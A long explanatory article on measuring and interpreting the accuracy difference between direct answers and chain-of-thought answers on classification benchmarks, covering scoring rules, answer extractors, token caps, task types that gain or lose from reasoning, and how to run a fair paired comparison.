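# Chain-of-thought prompting and benchmark accuracy: measuring, explaining and reporting the difference

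## What a classification score measures, and what changes when the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. An answer given without this reasoning is called a direct answer. On some classification tasks, a model that does no better than guessing when it answers directly gets 90% or more right when it reasons first, although the model itself is unchanged. Interpreting this difference requires understanding how the score is produced, starting with how the model generates text.

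### How a model's text becomes a score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) writes this as P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). Software then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a stop marker or the output reaches a length cap. Every token gets one pass through the same stack of layers, so a long answer takes far more computation than a short one. Each token can influence only the tokens after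 it.

A classification benchmark is a collection of items that each have one correct label from a short fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam", or the letters A to D. A correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising those wordings are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues describe this problem as central to the field, and fixed labels avoid it.

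Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label matches the correct one. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 1/k for k equally likely labels, or 50% with two labels and 25% with four. When some labels are more common than others, a model can score above 1/k without using the input by always giving the most common label. For example, if 70% of the items are "not spam", a model that always answers "not spam" scores 70%.

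An evaluator can get a label out of a model by letting it write and then applying an answer extractor, a rule or program that reads the final label out of the text. The alternative is to skip the writing and compute how probable each label would be as a continuation of the prompt. For a prompt x and a label y made of the tokens y₀ to yₘ₋₁, the calculation is

log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + … + log p(yₘ₋₁ | x, y₀, …, yₘ₋₂),

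and the label with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Comparing probabilities this way leaves no room for a chain of thought, unless the evaluator generates one first and adds it to x. It also needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold.

A score is therefore a property of the model, the prompt, the generation settings, the answer extractor and the scoring rule together. Changing any one of them can change the score substantially.

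The most extreme case Verma (2026) measured in *Inference for Reasoning Models* came from the generation settings. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, solved 0.08% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark when Verma capped its responses at 8 new tokens, and 93.18% when the cap was 1,024. At the lower cap, every response reached the limit, nearly always before giving an answer. GSM8K answers are numbers rather than labels, but a cap can also cut off a response before it gives a label.

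Verma also ran three answer extractors on one frozen set of responses to the same problems. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after the benchmark's answer marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it picked up intermediate arithmetic in some responses.

The scoring rule can distort a score even more. On a sample from MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, Verma found that Qwen3-14B scored 77.20% when a parser read the letter from its written answer. It scored 21.10% when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply, where the chat format did not reliably place the letter. Alone, the lower score would suggest that the model was guessing. The same kind of comparison showed a drop of only 1.6 points for Mistral-7B,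 so there is no standard correction.

Biderman and colleagues compared two common prompt styles on the harder part of ARC, a science-question benchmark. One style lists lettered options and asks for a letter, while the other leaves the options out and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answer texts. Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with the lettered list and 50.1% without it. GPT-NeoX-20B did better without the list, scoring 38.0% compared with 26.6%. Scores can also depend on the software that runs the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which the same weights varied by 16.6 points on GSM8K across five inference engines.

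Some evaluators state the whole set-up. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, used a prompt asking for a single capital letter, greedy decoding and, in most runs, a cap of 48 new tokens. The parser looked for a letter in parentheses or after an explicit answer phrase, and if it found neither, it took the last valid letter standing alone. The paper calculated chance accuracy from the number of options in each question. Although the prompt asked for one letter, 429 responses, about 0.08% of the total, reached the token cap. This is harmless, but readers couldn't know that if the paper didn't give the count.

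### One item under two prompts

Take an invented benchmark about a shop that accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The labels are VALID and INVALID, and one item says that a customer ordered a kettle on 2 March, received it on 9 March and sent it back on 6 April. The correct label is VALID. Given the instruction "Answer with the label only", a model might write:

> INVALID

Given the instruction "Justify the label, then give it", the same model might write:

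> Counting from the order on 2 March, the return came after 35 days, which would make it INVALID. But the rule counts from delivery on 9 March. From 9 March to 31 March is 22 days, and 6 April is 6 days later, so the customer returned the kettle after 28 days. Label: VALID

The direct answer is a token or two long and the reasoned response is about eighty, so the model does more computation when it reasons first. To answer directly, it has to choose the right starting date, count across the end of a month and compare the result with 30, all before it outputs its first token. In the longer response, it writes down 22, uses that to get 28, then compares 28 with 30. This computation is serial because each step needs the result of the one before, and the text holds the intermediate results.

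The label's probability in a direct answer depends only on the question, but when the model reasons first, it also depends on everything the model has just written, including any mistakes. If the model had miscounted and written 38 days, the label would probably have been INVALID. A model can give a justification, which is a stated reason for a particular label, before or after the label. A justification that comes after cannot have helped to choose the label, because the label depends only on the text before it.

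The label also has to be extracted from the response. The direct answer contains only a label, but a program that searches for the string "VALID" will also find it inside "INVALID". The longer response contains both labels, so an extractor that takes the first one returns INVALID and marks a correct response wrong, while one that takes the last returns VALID. The longer response is also more likely to hit a length cap, and under sampling it involves about eighty random draws, compared with one or two for the direct answer. An evaluator who swaps the first instruction for the second changes all of this at once.

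### From worked examples to reasoning by default

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) gave the practice its name. At the time, the usual prompt showed a model a few questions with their answers and then posed a new question. Wei and colleagues added a short worked solution before each answer, using eight such examples for most of their arithmetic benchmarks, and the model imitated the pattern. On GSM8K, this more than doubled the solve rate of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Models much below 100 billion parameters did not benefit. They produced fluent but illogical chains and often did worse than with the ordinary prompt. One of the tasks was in effect a two-label classification, in which a coin starts heads up, several people flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to determine whether it is still heads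 up.

Later that year Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples from the prompt and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." They queried the model once to produce the reasoning, then again with that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". A simple rule then picked out the first number or letter in the second reply. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

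Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. A setting usually called reasoning effort controls how much they write. OpenAI's documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max", with the supported range depending on the model. Users do not see the reasoning tokens but pay for them as output.

Several current models do not let users turn thinking off, which makes direct answers hard to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set the effort to "none". Google Cloud's documentation says that users cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, those two models control when and how much they think, and a request to disable thinking returns an error. In Anthropic's tests, a line in the prompt such as "answer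 directly without deliberating" did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. A response that contains only a label may therefore come after thousands of hidden tokens, in which case it is not a direct answer.

Defaults in evaluation software can hide this. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, the multiple-choice component has chain-of-thought turned off by default. With an older model, that default yields direct answers. With a reasoning model, it may only mean that the prompt doesn't request reasoning, which the model does anyway. A tight length cap adds to the problem because hidden reasoning counts towards it and can use it up before any label appears. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, far more than a cap of 48.

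### Elicitation, and the question a jump raises

Asking for a chain of thought is one form of elicitation, in which an evaluator chooses prompts, settings and tools to try to draw out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists others, including giving the model a command line or having it produce several answers and keeping the best. The institute is concerned about underestimating what models can do, and cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

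More elicitation does not always improve measurement. The right amount depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and tuning can overfit, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A company that will run the model as a filter that outputs only labels needs the direct-answer score, while someone asking whether the model could do the task at all needs the score it gets when it reasons first.

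Suppose a model scores 50% on a balanced two-label benchmark with the label-only prompt and 90% when it writes a justification before each label. Five explanations are possible, and more than one can hold for the same benchmark.

Before it writes any reasoning, the model may already have information in its internal state that determines the right label. This is called latent knowledge. The label-only format can prevent the model from using it, for instance by pushing the model towards INVALID regardless of the dates, which gives exactly 50% accuracy on a balanced benchmark. In that case, a better prompt without reasoning should close much of the gap.

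The model may instead not have the answer until it has worked through the steps. If it has to write down 22 and then 28 to get the label for the kettle, writing the steps lets it do serial computation that it could not complete before its first token, and rewording the label-only prompt will not replace that computation. The control experiments of Wei and colleagues favour this explanation for arithmetic.

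A third possibility is that the model did equally well both times, but the extractor failed to read some of the direct answers. If unreadable responses are scored as wrong, accuracy equals the parse rate (the share of responses that yield a valid label) multiplied by the accuracy on those responses. A parse rate of 55% and an accuracy of 91% on the readable responses give a score of 50%, the same as guessing between two labels. Scores far below chance suggest this kind of failure. Kojima and colleagues got 12.8% on the coin task without reasoning, and 53.8% when they changed the answer phrase.

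Option exploitation is accuracy gained by reasoning about the listed answer options rather than solving the question. An item that mentions both an order date and a delivery date looks designed to catch people who count from the order date. A model that writes this down can infer that INVALID is the trap and choose VALID without counting the days. This raises its score, but it may be no better at applying the returns rule.

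The remaining possible explanation is noise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. The choice of items adds more noise. With 10 items, a 40-point gap (5 right against 9) could easily be luck. With 500 items, the standard error of the difference is under 3 points if the two runs are independent, so luck would not explain a gap that large.

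Even on a large benchmark, however, a score can depend heavily on the prompt. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zhao and colleagues on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order of the examples in the prompt. That 39-point range is about the size of the jump in question, and it occurred without any change from direct answers to reasoning.

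## Which tasks gain from reasoning first, and which do not

The gain from reasoning first depends mainly on what the task requires the model to compute, so an evaluator can often estimate the gain before running any tests. It is largest when the label follows from a series of small, exact steps. It is usually small when the model only has to recall a fact or judge the tone of a text, and on a few kinds of task, reasoning first makes the labels less accurate.

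### From guessing to near-perfect labels

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, asked language models to imitate a logistic regressor, which is a simple statistical classifier. Theirs takes eight numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products and outputs a label:

label = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

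The weights and inputs were random. Each prompt included five solved examples that stated the weights, so the models had all the information they needed. To write out the solution, a model computes eight products one at a time, keeps a running total, and then gives the label. In one example, the total is −1.2465 after the first product, and adding the second product, −2.9536, brings it to −4.2001.

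On 200 test inputs, five small open-weight models scored between 45.5% and 51.5% when they gave the label directly. Guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so none did measurably better than guessing. When the models wrote out the calculation first, they scored between 99% and 100%.

These scores come from models that Cahlik and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples from many other random classifiers. They trained one copy of each model to give only the label and another to write out the calculation. Comparing two copies is less controlled than comparing one model under two prompts, but the training makes it unlikely that an unfamiliar format caused the guess-level scores.

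Models can beat chance on this task when answering directly if the classifier's weights never change. After fine-tuning on 2,000 inputs from a single classifier, Mistral NeMo labelled 89% of the test inputs correctly with no written steps, and Mistral 7B labelled 83% correctly. The other three models scored between 55.5% and 62%. A model that scores near chance when answering directly might therefore do better with more training.

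Reasoning cannot make up for missing information. In a second task, the models imitated a decision tree, which assigns a label after up to seven successive yes-or-no tests. With 20 solved examples in the prompt, direct answers were again at chance, and writing out the tests raised accuracy only to 67–70%. Twenty examples cannot cover every branch of a tree that deep. When the models instead learned the tree from 2,000 training inputs, accuracy was at least 95.5% with the tests written out, but still no more than 56.5% with direct answers.

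Mistakes also build up along a chain. In one version of the decision-tree task, the models wrote only the outcome of each test. Llama 3 8B got 99.5% of the first outcomes right, but only 74.5% of the seventh outcomes and 74.5% of the final labels.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar jump without any fine-tuning. Models read two statements and decided whether they contradict each other. For example, "If A then it is always the case that B" contradicts "A, but it is not the case that B" but is compatible with "It is not the case that B". On sentences from one standard dataset, GPT-4o scored 51.4% with direct answers and 94.3% when it reasoned first. But the gain depended heavily on the model. On the same items, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.4% to 69.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 68.8% to 63.9%. Task type predicts the average effect across models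 much better than the effect on any one model.

### Mathematics, logic and symbols

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on which tasks gain from reasoning first. For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, they searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by a mean of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as the coin-flip task), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across those three groups, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9. On all other tasks, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point gain as a success for reasoning, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for example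 by combining the answers to several prompts.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if people broadly agree on a formal system for expressing it. For example, "12 × 4" is symbolic because it can be expressed in arithmetic. No standard system covers the question of where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Some tasks fall in between. In some murder mysteries, for instance, the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity, but working out who had a motive takes common sense.

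Many of the apparent exceptions turned out to involve symbolic work. A navigation task that Sprague and colleagues had not classed as mathematics requires counting steps, and MMLU's Moral Scenarios section requires the model to answer two questions at once. A few exceptions remained, including a private dataset for rating dialogues.

Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Most datasets on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. Across 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant improvement under a strict threshold. Of these, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro, and another 16 were on two datasets designed to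 require several steps. "Almost no gain" therefore fairly describes the average, but individual datasets can differ.

On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. A single overall gain on such a mixed benchmark can mislead, because it mostly reflects the share of mathematical items. Evaluators can easily split a new benchmark the same way, but they can sort only some items in advance, by the question, and need the model's responses to sort the rest. Among the items without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

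To find out why these tasks gain, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In the returns example from the previous section, the plan is to count the days from delivery and compare the total with 30, and execution is the counting itself. The researchers had models write a plan for each problem, as a Python program for mathematics or as formal statements for logic, and then compared ways of getting from the plan to an answer.

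On many datasets, models that had a plan but had to answer immediately did not get most of the gain from chain of thought. They did better when they worked through the plan in writing, and in most settings better still when a Python interpreter or an automatic logic solver executed it. Chain of thought therefore helps on these problems mainly by letting the model carry out steps and keep track of the results. A question with several steps can gain little if each step is easy and leaves little to keep track of, because the model can often manage without writing anything down.

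These experiments used prompting to get reasoning from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the exact effect sizes are out of date. Which kinds of tasks benefit has changed less. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), a newer benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, shows benefits for arithmetic, algorithms, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It also includes 72 subject areas, many of them general knowledge, in which extra reasoning adds little or nothing.

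### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu and colleagues used six of them to look for cases where a chain of thought would hurt a model. They expected it to do so only where the reason people do worse would also apply to a language model.

One of these tasks uses artificial grammars, sets of rules about which letters can follow others. The prompt gives the model 15 strings that obey a hidden grammar, and the model classifies a new string as obeying it or not. Half of the 4,400 test strings obeyed the grammar, and the other half had one wrong letter. GPT-4o scored 87.5% with direct answers and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B lost 6 to 9 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

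The best-known result from the paper is a 36.3-point drop in accuracy between two different models. On a subset of 440 strings, GPT-4o scored 94% with direct answers, and the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. Other differences between the models could explain some of that gap. GPT-4o also scored 6.5 points higher on the subset than on the full set. On all 4,400 strings, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 23.1 points when it reasoned first, which is the better estimate of the effect of reasoning.

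Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the limits of language. A direct answer can draw on many weak regularities in the examples at once. A written chain favours patterns that are easy to put into words, and a complex grammar is hard to describe. The grammar scores alone cannot confirm this explanation, but another of their experiments supports it more directly.

In that experiment, models learned labels for lists of ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess and up to 15 passes through a list. One feature matched the label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could remember which colour went with which label. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get a whole list right when it answered directly, but 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give. It kept relying on that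 rule even though the correct labels were already in the prompt.

Reasoning first also lowered accuracy on face recognition. Models had to find a person among five pictures that all fitted the same description of features such as age, hair and eye colour, so a verbal description could not separate the candidates. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51.2%, and all six models tested scored lower with reasoning, although the difference was not significant for one.

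Liu and colleagues correctly expected no general loss on the three remaining tasks, which included the contradiction task. In another, models chose the best of four flats from long lists of features. Such lists overload human memory, but a model can reread the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained between 10 and 14 points from reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest version, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to return an answer after reasoning. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how well it could choose a flat.

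These are all 2024 models, so the losses may differ in size for current models. The experiments still help identify which tasks to check for losses.

### Labels that depend on judgement

People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment expresses sadness or appeals to loyalty. In *Larger Language Models Don’t Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested six models on such labels. An item could have several labels, so they used measures such as F1, which penalises both missing and wrong labels. Their prompts contained labelled examples, either alone or with reasoning an expert had written for each.

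Adding the reasoning greatly improved results on emotions for the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, but did little for the larger models. It did not improve results on moral concerns.

Chochlakis and colleagues then scrambled the examples so that the reasoning and labels no longer matched the comments beside them. The larger models still produced much the same labels. Their predictions from the original prompts were closer to these labels than to the correct ones. This suggests that the models' reasoning reflected expectations from training, with little influence from the examples. Human reviewers judged at least 90% of Llama 3 70B's chains reasonable, even though the models routinely missed sarcasm. The test used only 100 items per dataset, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

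Newer studies find gains of a few points. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompting strategies on news topics, question types, film reviews, irony and sarcasm. For larger models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a chain of thought typically added 1% to 3%.

The results for small models were much less stable. On a two-label sarcasm benchmark, Qwen3-8B rose from 32.1% to 58.6% when it reasoned first, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.5% to 56.2%. Qwen3-8B's direct score was far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it heavily favoured the wrong label. With reasoning, the two models scored within three points of each other, so the gain and the loss mostly reflect their different direct scores. A large gain on a task like this is weak evidence that reasoning helped the model understand sarcasm.

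The number of labels may matter as well. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, switched built-in reasoning on and off in seven models. Without examples in the prompt, the changes in F1 were:

| Task | Labels | Mean change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.5 points | −0.9 to +2.1 |
| Product reviews | 5 | +0.5 points | −10.2 to +12.2 |
| Emotions | 27 | +4.3 points | −6.1 to +16.0 |

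On film reviews, the models already scored between 94.8 and 98.2 without reasoning, so they had little room to improve. Telling disappointment from sadness takes a closer comparison, which may be why the models improved more on the emotion task. But the three datasets also differ in subject and style, so the number of labels might not be the cause.

Huang and Wang also report a much larger loss of 19.9 points on film reviews. Like the 36.3-point drop on artificial grammars, this is a difference between two models, here the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its base model, DeepSeek-V3. When Huang and Wang chose the best number of examples for each model, both scored 99.3.

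### What has changed with newer models

The instruction to think step by step is much less useful than it used to be. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the instruction's effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt.

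Among models without built-in reasoning, an instruction to reason first raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with an instruction to answer directly. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to respond when told to reason first.

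Reasoning can add a lot to accuracy even when the instruction to reason adds little. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought under either prompt, so the comparison measures only the effect of asking for more. Many of the older models also reasoned briefly when the prompt didn't specify how to answer. Meincke and colleagues found that the instruction to reason made a smaller difference compared with that default than compared with an instruction to answer directly.

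The instruction also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less consistent. Its average improved, but the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. Reasoning introduced occasional errors on questions the model otherwise got right.

Measuring the effect of reasoning in a newer model requires a setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-5.4 has one, which Jiang and Zhai used in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026). Their prompts describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends.

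| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 1,014 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 1,641 |
| High | 99.9% | 2,052 |

Most of the gain came from the first thousand tokens. Reasoning still raised a 2026 model's accuracy by more than 20 points on a simple two-label task. The cause is less certain, because a person at the end of a line appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to answer the question. The model may have needed its reasoning to find that statement in a long list rather than to make a chain of inferences.

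At high effort, with 2,048 people in the line, GPT-5.4 scored 94% on one wording of the task but 65% on an equivalent one, where it used an average of 16,641 reasoning tokens. With reasoning off, it scored 67.5% on that second wording. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the statements in this test, so the length of the line may not fully explain these results.

Newer models can also gain from reasoning on non-symbolic tasks. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models use images and measurements to sort 1,500 alerts from a sky survey into five classes, such as asteroids and supernovae. Turning on built-in reasoning added 11.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.4 for GPT-5.4. A mid-sized Qwen model showed no clear change, and the smallest Qwen model got worse. The prompt also asked for a scientific rationale, so the models with reasoning turned off were probably not giving strictly direct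 answers. Every model scored below 8% on one class. The paper suggests that telling active galactic nuclei from variable stars requires measurements over time, which the models did not have.

On other tasks, reasoning takes longer and does not reliably improve accuracy. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumours. Turning reasoning on did not improve accuracy and often lowered it, and each answer took more than 100 times as long. A model that does not know a code is unlikely to deduce it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models also have no consistent advantage on theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a person believes.

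Reasoning first may not improve accuracy even on a symbolic task once a model has nearly mastered it. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking for palindromes. Gemma4-31B did equally well with and without reasoning on four tasks that it had almost solved. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at the palindrome test.

Increasing the effort of a model that already reasons is a separate change from turning reasoning on. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, studied models that grade other models' answers. In one task, ten reasoning models were each given a difficult exam question, the verified answer and a candidate answer, and judged whether the candidate answer was correct. Their mean accuracy was 96.5%, and switching between low and medium effort changed it by 0.1 percentage points on average.

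The prompt gave the judges the solution to each exam question, so they only had to compare two answers. This is much easier than solving the question and leaves little room for extra reasoning to help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also limited the differences they could find by treating the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on an item. An error that most judges shared would therefore not be counted. On the 47 items with lower agreement, Vaugrante and Hagendorff set the correct verdicts by hand, and the average difference was still only 0.3 points. The study did not test the judges with reasoning off, so it cannot show whether they needed any.

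### Estimating the effect before a run

A practical first step is to write the shortest justification that establishes the answer to a typical item, then count its intermediate results. The kettle item needs two (22 days and 28 days). The logistic regressor needs eight products and a running total, while a film review often needs none. This rule of thumb works best for tasks with exact steps.

The direct score also limits how much reasoning first can help. A model that already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 points, however many steps the task has. So a benchmark that showed a large gain in 2024 may show none with a current model.

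| Feature of the task | Expected effect of reasoning first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label follows from several exact steps, and the model has the information it needs | Large gain, sometimes from chance to above 90% | Logistic regressor: about 50% to at least 99% |
| The model lacks information that it needs | Limited gain, or none | Decision tree with 20 examples: about 50% to 67–70% |
| The label depends on recalling a fact or code | Little or no gain | Tumour diagnosis codes: no improvement |
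| The labels are numerous and closely related | Modest gain that varies by model | 27 emotions: 4.3 points on average |
| The direct score is already close to 100% | Little change, possibly a small loss | Film reviews: −0.9 to +2.1 points |
| The pattern is hard to put into words, or a simple rule has exceptions | Possible loss | Artificial grammars, GPT-4o: 87.5% to 64.4% |
| The model already reasons, and the prompt only asks for more | Small change in either direction | Science questions: −3.3 to +3.1 points |

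## Setting up the comparison between direct answers and justified answers

The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning first is a paired comparison, in which the same model labels the same items twice, once directly and once after writing its reasoning. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything else the same across the two runs.

### Running the comparison, step by step

The comparison starts with a fixed set of items and label definitions, and both prompts include the same definitions. If only the reasoning prompt mentions that the 30 days run from delivery, the comparison partly measures the effect of that hint.

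The next step is to set aside some items for developing the prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three non-overlapping sets: two to five items for first experiments, a tuning set for trying out prompts and settings, and an evaluation set for the final run. It suggests putting 70–80% of the items in the tuning set, but adds that the set's absolute size matters more than its share. A paired comparison has little to tune, so most of the items can usually go to the final run. Both prompts should get the same amount of tuning, because revising one ten times and the other not at all would bias the result.

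Then write a single template with one slot that changes between conditions:

```
Decide whether the customer returned the item in time.

VALID: the return came no more than 30 days after delivery.
INVALID: the return came more than 30 days after delivery.

Item: {text of the item}

Give your answer on its own line, as "Label: VALID" or
"Label: INVALID". {slot}
```

For a direct answer, the slot contains "Write only that line." For a reasoned answer, it contains "Before that line, explain step by step which label fits." The answer extractor can look for the same line in both conditions.

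Published comparisons often change more than whether the model writes out its reasoning. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a study of legal AI, added a reasoning scaffold to a GPT-5.2 prompt and kept the cases and the output format fixed. Under the scaffold, the model had to identify the legal question, list the provisions that might apply, match the facts to each legal element and rule out similar provisions. These instructions also supply a method, so any gain could come from the method rather than from writing out the reasoning. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can describe the method in both prompts and ask for written steps in only one.

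If the prompts include worked examples, both should use the same examples in the same order, with reasoning added only in the reasoned condition. But that reasoning may also contain useful information, such as which date to count from. An additional prompt can test for this by including the reasoning in the examples but requiring only a label for the new item.

The token limit should be the same in both conditions and high enough that no response reaches it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested GPT-5 on binary addition at medium reasoning effort, and between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. The paper counted these responses as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some problem sizes. Neither score is a good estimate of what the model could do, since the problems that use up the limit may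 well be the harder ones. A small pilot run will show how long the responses get. If any response in the final run still reaches the limit, both conditions should be rerun with a higher one.

Sampling settings should match too. Greedy decoding is the simplest choice, but Microsoft's 2025 documentation lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models. An evaluator who can't control the sampling can average out some of the noise by running each item several times in each condition. Alternating between conditions also helps, because any change on the provider's side then affects both.

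The comparison should set the reasoning effort explicitly. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while all earlier models it lists default to medium effort. A request that omits the setting could therefore get direct answers from one model and reasoned answers from another.

Finally, researchers should save every prompt and full response, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tests models on a legal benchmark, reports a flaw in its answer extractor that was found after the main runs. The researchers had not kept the raw responses from those runs, so they could not count the answers the extractor had misread.

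Logs can also show that a condition never ran. Earlier versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 got 7 of 11 items right at low reasoning effort. The paper later withdrew the claim because no saved script reproduced the result, the test program did not use the low-effort setting, and the model got all 11 right when low effort was explicitly requested.

### Getting a true direct answer

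The easiest way to get a direct answer is to tell the model to write only the label, but models do not always follow this instruction. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Amazon's Nova Pro was asked for a single letter but wrote about 260 tokens, mostly a paragraph justifying its choice.

Prefilling gives the evaluator more control. The evaluator writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Answer:" or "Label:", and the model continues from there. A cap of a few tokens then leaves the model no room to reason in the visible text. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes the technique for older Claude models, but Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Agno's software now adds a user message after the prefilled text for models that do not support prefilling, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI,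 and LiteLLM* (2026). The request then succeeds, so the evaluator may not notice that the model has started a new reply instead of continuing after "Label:".

Comparing label probabilities is stricter because the model writes nothing. It works best with a prefilled "Label:", so that the label is the next thing the model would write. However, Microsoft also lists token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models.

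Some reasoning models normally write their reasoning between two markers but have a non-thinking mode that leaves this block empty. They can still reason in the text that follows. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models in this mode on mathematics and science questions. Using another model as a judge, they found reasoning in the visible text of 92–100% of the responses.

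On one mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 82.9% in non-thinking mode and 92.8% in thinking mode. The non-thinking responses averaged 958 tokens and included visible reasoning, so the 10-point gap is the effect of additional reasoning. The gap between thinking mode and a direct answer could be much larger. The sample prompt in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step", which may explain much of the visible reasoning. To get direct answers, an evaluator needs both an empty thinking block and an instruction to give only the label.

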